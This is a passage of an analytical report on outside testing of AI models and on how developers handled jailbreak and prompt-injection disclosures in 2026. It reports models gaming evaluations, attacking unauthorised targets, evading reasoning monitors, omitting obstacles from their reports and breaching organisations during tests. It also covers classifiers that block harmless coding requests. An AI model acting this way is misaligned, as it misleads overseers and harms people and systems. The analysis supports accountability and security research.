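The change of problems probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A score of 25.2 percent on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If Epoch's set had contained all 180, those answers alone would have been nearly 16 percent of 290. The released model also differed from the announced one, since OpenAI said it had tuned o3 for speed, according to Gülen (2025) in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*. Epoch had already found a similar discrepancy for a smaller model, o3-mini, and a comment quoted in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* says that Epoch lacked "full insight into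 their methods". Epoch could show that OpenAI's result did not carry over to its own set-up, but it needed information from OpenAI to explain why.

Epoch was not a fully independent check on OpenAI, which had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see the problems and solutions, except for a set that Epoch was holding back. Under their agreement, Epoch could not reveal the funding until the day OpenAI announced o3. The public learned of it from a footnote in an updated paper. Fortune (2025) reports that an Epoch contractor complained that mathematicians who had written problems did not know about the funding either.

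Four months later, Epoch published a score less than half of OpenAI's. It could do so because its contract let it evaluate any model and publish the results. The funding did not prevent this unwelcome finding, but readers in December could not take the funding into account because it was secret.

### Choosing the best of many private tests

A developer can also publish a score that it did obtain but that is too high because it picked the best of several. Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of AI models run by LMArena, shows users two anonymous answers to their question, asks which is better, and turns the votes into a score for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions there, and that only the version they released got a public score. Meta tested 27 versions in March 2025, shortly before it released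 Llama 4, or 43 counting a separate ranking for models that read images.

Every measured score includes some luck, because it depends on which users voted and what they asked. If a company tests ten identical models and publishes the highest score, it publishes the luckiest one. Singh and colleagues entered the same small model twice under different names, and it scored 1,069 and 1,052, with margins of error of about 21 points. If those are 95 percent margins, the standard deviation is about 11 points. If the errors are also normally distributed, the best of ten identical entries would on average score about 1.5 standard deviations, or 17 points, too high, and the best of 27 about 2 standard deviations, or 22 points.

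LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two margins overlap, so the 17-point difference is within normal statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can choose between two noisy scores will choose the higher one. Four other models ranked between the two identical entries, so noise of this size was enough to change a model's position.

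LMArena's stronger argument is that the advantage fades. It keeps collecting votes after a model's release, and those votes played no part in choosing which version to release, so a lucky score drifts back towards the true one. It estimates that about 11 points of the effect remain after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. It also objects, fairly, that the researchers' simulation used an arbitrary spread between versions, so the 100-point gain they reported is not evidence about the real ranking. The researchers' paper also gives the simulated gain as about 100 points for ten versions and about 50 for twenty. These figures can't both describe the same simulation, because testing more versions can only raise the expected best score.

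Fresh votes do not remove real differences between versions. When Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, the versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models in between. A company can use private tests to find the version voters like most, and that version will keep its lead. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps companies release better models, but the version voters like most may not be the best one for other uses. LMArena first replied that it publishes only the released model's score, which disappointed Willison. He noted that this policy still lets a company choose among dozens of versions while the other scores stay hidden.

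The critics also had a stake, since most of them worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete in the ranking. They began the study after noticing that users saw their own model less often than those of larger rivals. LMArena denied favouring anyone and said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Companies with a grievance may have more reason than academics to do this kind of work, and Cohere had its own models, so it could enter the same one twice.

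### Rivals that tested each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and both published the results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its filters for the other. Anthropic could not run the tests that needed access to a model's private reasoning, but OpenAI read the Claude models' reasoning and quoted it in its report.

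Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests gave broadly similar results for o3. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's own models overall, or better. They found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 much more willing to help simulated users with plainly harmful requests, such as planning attacks. OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, and that o3 and Sonnet 4 did best in its tests for scheming.

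OpenAI also said that it had found similar strengths in its reasoning models internally, and that the weaknesses Anthropic found largely matched its own research priorities. The first statement confirms the strengths Anthropic found, but only in general terms. The second is weaker evidence, because a company can prioritize a problem without having measured how bad it is.

The exchange also showed how outsiders can misjudge a model. Anthropic ran most of its tests in software it had built for Claude. OpenAI's models struggled with the format, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors when using tools in about 6 percent of all conversations. The software also dropped the models' hidden reasoning between turns, as ARC Prize's standard harness did a year later. Bowman and colleagues reported these problems and did not give precise scores for some of the affected tests. OpenAI found that its automatic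 grader had made mistakes in one jailbreak test, and after allowing for them it rated the Claude models level with o3.

An outsider may test a model badly because it doesn't know how the model works best, while the developer does know and may make its own model look better than it is. Both companies showed each other their results before publication, which helps catch outsiders' mistakes. This could also let a developer soften criticism, though neither company reported that this happened.

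### Results that outsiders confirmed

Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI security, measured how often recent models cheat by exploiting gaps in a test instead of doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent across 25 scenarios. The rate was 4.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

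This agrees with what OpenAI had said about its new models. OpenAI had tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible hacking task would attack targets it had no permission to attack, and Astra never did. In its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes, OpenAI said the newer model performed about as well as Astra on most tests of this kind. Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself and controls the conclusions. It also develops safety tests with Nvidia, but still ranked an Nvidia model among the worst.

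Outside and in-house results also agreed that the older GPT-5.6 Sol behaved badly. METR had found that Sol cheated more than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In September OpenAI reported that Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked unauthorised targets in 48 percent of its test cases.

Agreement between outside and in-house results doesn't prove that the low rates for newer models will hold in ordinary use, because a model that recognises a test can behave well for both testers.

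Sometimes a developer and outsiders draw different conclusions from similar evidence. In November 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached one of its thresholds for autonomous AI. Days earlier, METR had published an estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up in the company's research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi argues that Anthropic could not be confident of its decision after that estimate. The estimate concerned a newer internal model, though he considers the two models reasonably close in ability. The dispute is about how much acceleration should count, so more testing would not resolve it.

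### Bad news from the developers themselves

Developers do publish findings that make them look bad. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had breached three organisations during tests. When OpenAI announced Astra, it said the model's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, although the company relies partly on monitoring to catch misbehaviour. In its system card for GPT-6.2, OpenAI reported that the new models had become easier to jailbreak, which led it to adjust what they refuse, and that they were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work.

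These disclosures are evidence that developers report problems too, but some are stronger than others. Organisations whose systems a model has breached may discover the breach themselves, so the developer has a strong reason to disclose it first. Independent testers would probably have noticed weaker resistance to jailbreaks soon after release. Sol's 48 percent appeared in an announcement where it made Astra's zero look impressive.

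The finding about Astra's reasoning is better evidence of candour, because OpenAI could have said nothing about it for some time without being contradicted. OpenAI got this result by asking the models to evade monitoring and checking how well they hid their reasoning. Customers see at most a summary of that reasoning, so they could not easily have run the same test.

Even so, outsiders see only the problems a company decides to publish. The three breaches and the monitoring result show that developers sometimes report serious problems, but not how many they leave out.

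### What publication terms could hide

Contracts can limit what outsiders report even when the outsiders are honest and the developer never objects. The terms vary widely:

| Outside test | Payment from the developer | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post |
| METR on Claude Opus 5.5 | None | Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft, and METR approved the final text |
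| Epoch AI on Grok 4 | Fee and computing credits from xAI | No non-disclosure agreement, and Epoch publishes whatever the result |
| Epoch AI on o3 | OpenAI had paid for the benchmark | Epoch could publish scores but not share the problems |

In these tests, developers that paid did not have more control. xAI paid for its test, and its model scored 2 percent on FrontierMath's hardest problems. The developer had the most say over the text in the two unpaid tests.

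METR explains the Sol terms in a footnote. It had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the post only for confidential information, and it says that it changed none of its conclusions, main points or tone as a result. METR could freely publish anything based only on information that is now public, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

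OpenAI's right to block publication matters because some of METR's most important conclusions depended on confidential information. OpenAI's monitoring reassured METR because the company had shared incidents from inside its own offices. If those incidents had alarmed METR instead, OpenAI could have blocked that conclusion because it relied on the same confidential material, while a reassuring one would have been allowed. Readers of a favourable report can't tell whether the evaluator found no problems or wasn't allowed to report them, unless the evaluator describes the terms it worked under, as METR did.

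A veto can also have an effect even if the developer never uses it. An evaluator who expects a dispute may phrase a finding more cautiously or avoid a question whose answer it could not publish, and the final report would not show this. The evaluator's wish to be invited back adds to the pressure and would remain even without a veto.

Non-disclosure agreements have a legitimate purpose, since developers would share less without some protection. METR considers it reasonable for developers to check reports for trade secrets. A narrower agreement could protect technical details while letting the evaluator publish its overall judgement of the risk, including the fact that it had seen something worrying.

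A test's scope can also leave gaps. METR (2026) had API access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days, half the minimum that Charnock and colleagues propose for their lowest level of access. It studied how much the model could speed up AI research, but not whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds or whether the model had particular goals or tendencies. METR's summary appears in Anthropic's system card, where a hurried reader could mistake it for approval of the whole document. METR warns against this in the Sol footnote, saying that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

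## How developers responded to reported findings

Reporting a flaw makes a model safer only if someone acts on the report, and usually only the developer can. Developers responded very differently to three disclosures made in 2026, which concerned Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, two Kimi models from Moonshot AI, and Lockdown Mode, a security setting in ChatGPT.

### The jailbreak that took Claude Fable 5 offline

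In June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for trusted cyber defenders. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak for Fable 5. Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

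| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The US government orders Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, and Anthropic suspends both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide with a new classifier |

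Amazon reportedly told Anthropic about the jailbreak first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, also discussed it with US officials and raised wider concerns about what leading models can do. Feedbagel's *Amazon alert leads White House to force takedown of Anthropic's Fable 5*, an aggregator's summary of press reports, dates Amazon's call to the night of Thursday 11 June. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune's *Fix this code* that it was unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards or when it first contacted Anthropic. The order came three days after the launch, so Anthropic had little time to respond, but outsiders can't tell exactly how much without knowing when Amazon first contacted it.

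The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind.

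### What is known of the government's reasons

The government's letter gave no specific reasons, and officials described their evidence to Anthropic only verbally, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic inferred that the jailbreak had prompted the order, and later confirmed that the order followed Amazon's report. Security professionals who opposed the order understood the government to be arguing that Fable 5 gave attackers abilities no other model offered.

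Other reasons for the order have been reported only second-hand. *What Anthropic’s Fable 5 Ban Reveals About AI National Security Risks*, from AInauten, another aggregator, relays a report that officials worried about China and others gaining indirect access. A flaw in Fable 5's safeguards does not fully explain the order, because it also covered Mythos 5, which the public could not use. Officials may also have been concerned about the underlying model's abilities.

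Politics may also have played a part. The Pentagon had recently named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and senior officials had clashed with the company over AI regulation, domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic had made matters worse by asking Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat", to review Amazon's report. One anonymous source is weak evidence, but the government has not published a technical case that would settle whether politics played a part.

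### Anthropic's case that the finding was minor

Anthropic argued that Amazon's method was narrow. It had produced a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic added that all safeguards in the industry have narrow gaps, so a government that recalled models over such gaps would stop nearly every launch.

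On 30 June Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Its 12 June statement had not mentioned this. Anthropic said every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could also find the vulnerabilities in the report.

This is good evidence that Amazon's examples were harmless, but weaker evidence that the method was. Moussouris says the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. If weaker models can find all of those flaws, these tests can't show what else a stronger model can do. To show that the method did not expose the model's most dangerous abilities, someone would have to try it on code with flaws that only the strongest models can find. Anthropic says the method exposed no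 such abilities, but its account of the testing covers only the flaws in the report.

### An outside reading of Amazon's report

Moussouris gave her own account in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, from Luta Security, which she runs. She created the first programmes at Microsoft and the Pentagon to pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic had shown her the report privately, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it.

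She concluded that Fable 5 had done ordinary defensive work. Defenders need a model that can find flaws in their code, repair them and test the repairs. The researchers had needed several manual steps to get the model to do anything more. An attacker could use the same ability, but in her view the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", because any fix would make the model worse at defence.

Moussouris is more independent than an invited evaluator in some respects. Willison (2026) quotes an article in The Atlantic in which she says that Anthropic is not paying her. She also sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. But Anthropic chose her, and she already had a firm view of export controls. She had spent years helping to renegotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of arms and sensitive technology, after its 2013 wording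 accidentally covered the reporting of software flaws.

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter against the controls, and about 100 security professionals signed it. Moussouris, who also signed, notes that the other signatories had not read the report. Their signatures are therefore evidence of how much defenders value such models, but not of how serious the jailbreak was.

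Amazon also had a stake in the matter. It is a major investor in Anthropic, sells Fable 5 through its cloud service and takes part in Project Glasswing. An investor has little to gain from exaggerating a flaw that could take the product off the market, which makes the report more credible. Amazon's position may also explain why the report had so much effect, since few outside researchers work for someone who can call the White House. Amazon's researchers are external by the definition used here, but their circumstances were very different from those of an academic with a subscription.

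### The 99 percent figure and its cost

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier that, by Anthropic's own measurement, blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The company says the answers that still get through may lack the detail an attacker would need. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to the older Opus 4.8.

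Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also attributes this judgment to the company. If this account is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when it restricted the model.

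The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not say how many more. Even a small increase could affect many users. For example, if Fable 5 received a million coding requests a day and 100 of them used Amazon's technique, the classifier would block 99 of those. If it also wrongly blocked an extra 0.5 percent of the rest, it would stop about 5,000 more harmless requests, or about 50 for each request it correctly blocked.

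The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had complained about refusals even before the ban. Anthropic had set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. It calls this the safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

After the model's return, Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers should block. The company prohibits writing malware and attacking power grids. It classes finding vulnerabilities as low-risk if other models can already find them, and expects to allow many such requests. By Anthropic's own standards, the new classifier mostly targets low-risk behaviour. Blocked users also get an answer from Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same flaws. The classifier probably did more to end the ban than to stop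 attackers, though blocking a wider range of requests might catch a more dangerous, unreported variation of the technique.

### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Anthropic also made changes that go beyond Amazon's technique. It opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and began setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. It promised US government testers earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it started work on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, so that companies and governments could agree on when a finding calls for action.

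The draft scale runs from 0 to 4 and combines four scores:

- **Capability gain** measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth** measures how many kinds of attack the same technique works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation** measures how little skill and effort an attacker needs to use it.
- **Discoverability** measures how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

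A jailbreak with zero capability gain gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would probably get that rating.

Measuring a single jailbreak against existing tools makes sense, since an attacker gains nothing from a model that only does what free software does. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before then would have rated much higher than one that lets a model find it today, because every scanner now detects it.

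But the same rule could make the whole industry look safer than it is. If five companies' models can all write a dangerous exploit once jailbroken, each company can point to the other four and report little capability gain. The scale is still a draft, and Anthropic has asked for criticism. Outsiders would also need to apply the scale, because companies have an interest in giving their own jailbreaks low scores.

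### Moonshot and the unanswered email

In July 2026 the security firm Mindgard jailbroke two of Moonshot's models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, and got them to give advice on biological weapons and assassinations. According to *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), a bdnews24.com article relaying BBC reporting, Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again a week later. Mindgard published its findings on 12 September. It says Moonshot made contact only after the BBC asked the company for comment that month, at least five weeks after the first email.

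Moonshot then said it was reviewing the matter internally, welcomed outside testing and was talking to Mindgard. It also told Mindgard that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in Moonshot's own tests. A high refusal rate doesn't answer the finding, since Moonshot's next flagship also refused nearly all direct requests but could still be jailbroken in FAR.AI's November test, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*. Moonshot may have largely completed that model's training before the review began.

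Moonshot did not dispute the findings but criticised Mindgard for publishing them, according to *פרצת אבטחה מסוכנת*, a report from the Israeli news site Ynet. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, replied that Moonshot had known since 27 July and that his firm had left out the key details of its method. Mindgard waited 47 days, about half the 90 days that the teams who extracted text from chatbots allowed. Mindgard had no sign that anyone at Moonshot was working on a fix, so the shorter wait seems defensible.

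Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Mindgard sent its first email on 27 July. If K3 Swarm uses those weights, as its name suggests, and Moonshot kept to its schedule, the warning came too late for the company to fix the model before people could download it.

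It is also unclear how much harm the jailbreak could do. Mint notes that Mindgard did not establish whether the models' advice on weapons or assassinations would work. Mindgard also believed that a jailbroken K2.6 could let hackers run code on the computers hosting the model and reach the internet from there, which would be a more conventional security problem.

### A leak in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

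Lockdown Mode protects ChatGPT users from prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in, for example, a web page. These instructions can make the model send the user's private data to the attacker. Lockdown Mode turns off or limits features that connect ChatGPT to the outside world, such as live web browsing and file downloads. OpenAI first offered it to business customers and began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June 2026, according to its *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026).

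Researchers at the security company Check Point found a way to get data out of ChatGPT with Lockdown Mode on. The flaw was in the application around the model. It also let attackers show fake login pages and offer malicious software. Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* reports that in an older desktop version of ChatGPT, an attacker could receive a user's messages without the user clicking anything.

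OpenAI fixed the flaw on its servers on 18 September, so users did not have to install anything. Check Point repeated its test and confirmed that the attack no longer worked. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported the flaw seven weeks later, on 6 November. The press accounts do not give the date Check Point told OpenAI, so the response time is unknown.

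Check Point had also reported an earlier data leak in ChatGPT, which OpenAI closed on 20 February 2026. According to Check Point's *When AI Trust Breaks*, OpenAI had already identified the underlying problem. Check Point argues that such cases show why AI companies need independent researchers, though it sells security products and so has a commercial interest in the claim. The February leak is weak evidence for it, since OpenAI already knew of the problem. The Lockdown Mode flaw is stronger evidence, because nothing in the published accounts suggests that OpenAI had noticed it.

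### The responses compared

The table sets these cases beside others in which outsiders reported a problem and the developer's response is at least partly known.

| Finding | Access used | Time to respond | What changed | Did an outsider check the fix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in face-analysis products, 2018 | Black-box | New versions within about seven months | Much smaller gaps between groups in the products the study named | Yes, in a repeat audit |
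| Bias in a hospital algorithm, 2019 | Inputs, scores and patient records | Not stated | A new version that predicted health as well as cost | Researchers helped to build it |
| Training data from ChatGPT, 2023 | Black-box | Not stated | OpenAI apparently blocked the attack | Not directly, but fine-tuning later brought out memorised articles |
| Model width from public APIs, 2024 | Grey-box | About three months | Google and OpenAI limited a combination of settings | Yes, and a slower method still worked on OpenAI's API |
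| Whole books from four chatbots, 2025 | Black-box | Three of the four companies acknowledged the report | No announced fix | Yes, the method still worked on some systems after 90 days |
| ChatGPT data leak, 2026 | Ordinary use of the product | Not stated | OpenAI closed the leak | Not stated |
| Cyber jailbreak of GPT-5.5, 2026 | Invited testing before launch | Before launch | Several updates to the safeguards | No, because of a configuration error |
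| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Black-box | Unknown before the ban, 18 days after it | A new classifier | Government testers did, according to Anthropic |
| Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, 2026 | Black-box | At least five weeks | An internal review, with no fix announced by the end of September | No |
| ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, 2026 | Ordinary use of the product | Not stated | OpenAI closed the leak | Yes, the attack failed |

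The Lockdown Mode fix has the clearest result, because the people who found the flaw reran the attack and it failed. The repeat audit of face-analysis products found large improvements, but some gaps remained. For most of the other cases, the public has only the developer's statement about the fix or no information at all.

The missing response times also make companies harder to compare. Security researchers often publish the dates of their first report and of each reply, and developers could do the same. Of the three 2026 disclosures, only Mindgard's account gives the date of the first report.

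### Fixing one method or the whole class

A developer can block the specific method that outsiders reported or remove the weakness that made it possible. The new version of the hospital algorithm removed the cause of its bias by no longer relying on predicted costs alone. OpenAI appears to have blocked the reported extraction attack on ChatGPT, but the memorised text stayed in the model's weights.

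OpenAI closed the gap that Check Point had used, but Check Point had found a different leak months earlier, so other routes may exist. Lockdown Mode stops only the last step of an attack, when data leaves ChatGPT. OpenAI says in its help pages that hidden instructions can still appear in an uploaded file and affect the model's answers. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* calls the feature a "band-aid" and notes that years of research have not solved prompt injection. Still, blocking the last step is sensible because it protects the user's data even if nobody ever solves that problem.

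It is less clear how broadly Anthropic's classifier works. The company says the classifier targets the behaviour in Amazon's report, so it should catch more than one wording of a request. But the 99 percent figure is for the specific technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier handles related ones.

Outsiders could measure whether a fix works beyond the reported examples without any special access. For example, a team with 100 variations of a jailbreak could give the developer 50 and withhold the other 50 until the fix is finished. If the new safeguards then blocked 49 of the disclosed variations but only 20 of the withheld ones, the developer could truthfully report a success rate of 98 percent, while the rate for variations it had not seen would be 40 percent. If the safeguards instead blocked 47 of the withheld variations, the team would have good evidence that the developer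 had fixed the wider weakness. The team could hand over the withheld variations right after the test, so the delay would leave users exposed for only a short time. None of the public accounts of the three 2026 disclosures describes a test like this.

Developers have a reasonable excuse for blocking jailbreak methods one at a time. A model's tendency to comply with an unusual request comes from its weights as a whole, so an engineer can't find and correct it like a specific mistake in ordinary software. Training the model to refuse more requests also makes it refuse harmless ones. Anthropic says that it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks. If so, it is more useful to ask how much effort the next jailbreak takes and how much harm it allows, and blocking one method can still help with both.

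### What predicts a strong response

The seriousness of a finding seems to be a poor predictor of how strong the response will be. The Fable 5 jailbreak led to the most drastic response, although Anthropic and the outside expert who read the report both considered it minor. The report of the Kimi jailbreak, which concerned biological weapons, initially got no reply. The comparison is imperfect because nobody has shown that the Kimi models' advice would work, and because the government, not Anthropic, decided to restrict Fable 5.

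Outside pressure is a better predictor of how developers respond. Mindgard wrote to Moonshot in July, but Moonshot agreed to discuss the finding only in September, after Mindgard had published and the BBC had started asking questions. Moonshot might have replied eventually without them, but the face-analysis audits also suggest that pressure matters, because the companies named in the first study improved more than those it had left out. For Fable 5 the pressure came from the government, and Anthropic had a new classifier ready in less than three weeks.

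A developer's response also depends on the kind of flaw. OpenAI could close the Lockdown Mode gap by changing its own software, without retraining a model or refusing more requests. Companies have little reason to delay fixes like this, which take little work and are easy to check. OpenAI would probably have been slower if the fix had made ChatGPT noticeably worse for millions of users. A company's options also depend on how much control it has over the model. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for everyone within hours, but Moonshot could not have done that with weights that people had already downloaded.

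The reporter's standing may also affect how developers respond. Amazon had a commercial relationship with Anthropic and access to senior officials, and Check Point had reported a flaw to OpenAI before, while Mindgard apparently had only an email address. A clear channel for reports would reduce the advantage of having such connections. Anthropic's HackerOne programme is a step towards this, although it opened only after the ban.

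Ten cases are too few to separate these explanations, especially as several often apply at once. The Fable 5 case involved a well-connected reporter, a closed model and a government order, and any one of these might have been enough to bring a fast response. Quick, quiet fixes are also probably more common than the published cases suggest. Researchers may never write about a flaw that is fixed within a week, while journalists want stories about researchers whom companies ignore.

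Pressure can also lead a developer to choose the wrong fix. Under a ban, Anthropic had every reason to block Amazon's technique as thoroughly as possible and little reason to worry about refusing programmers' harmless requests. Those programmers had no part in the negotiations, and the public still doesn't know how many of their requests the classifier blocks. If companies published this number with each fix, outsiders could judge whether the added protection justified blocking those requests.
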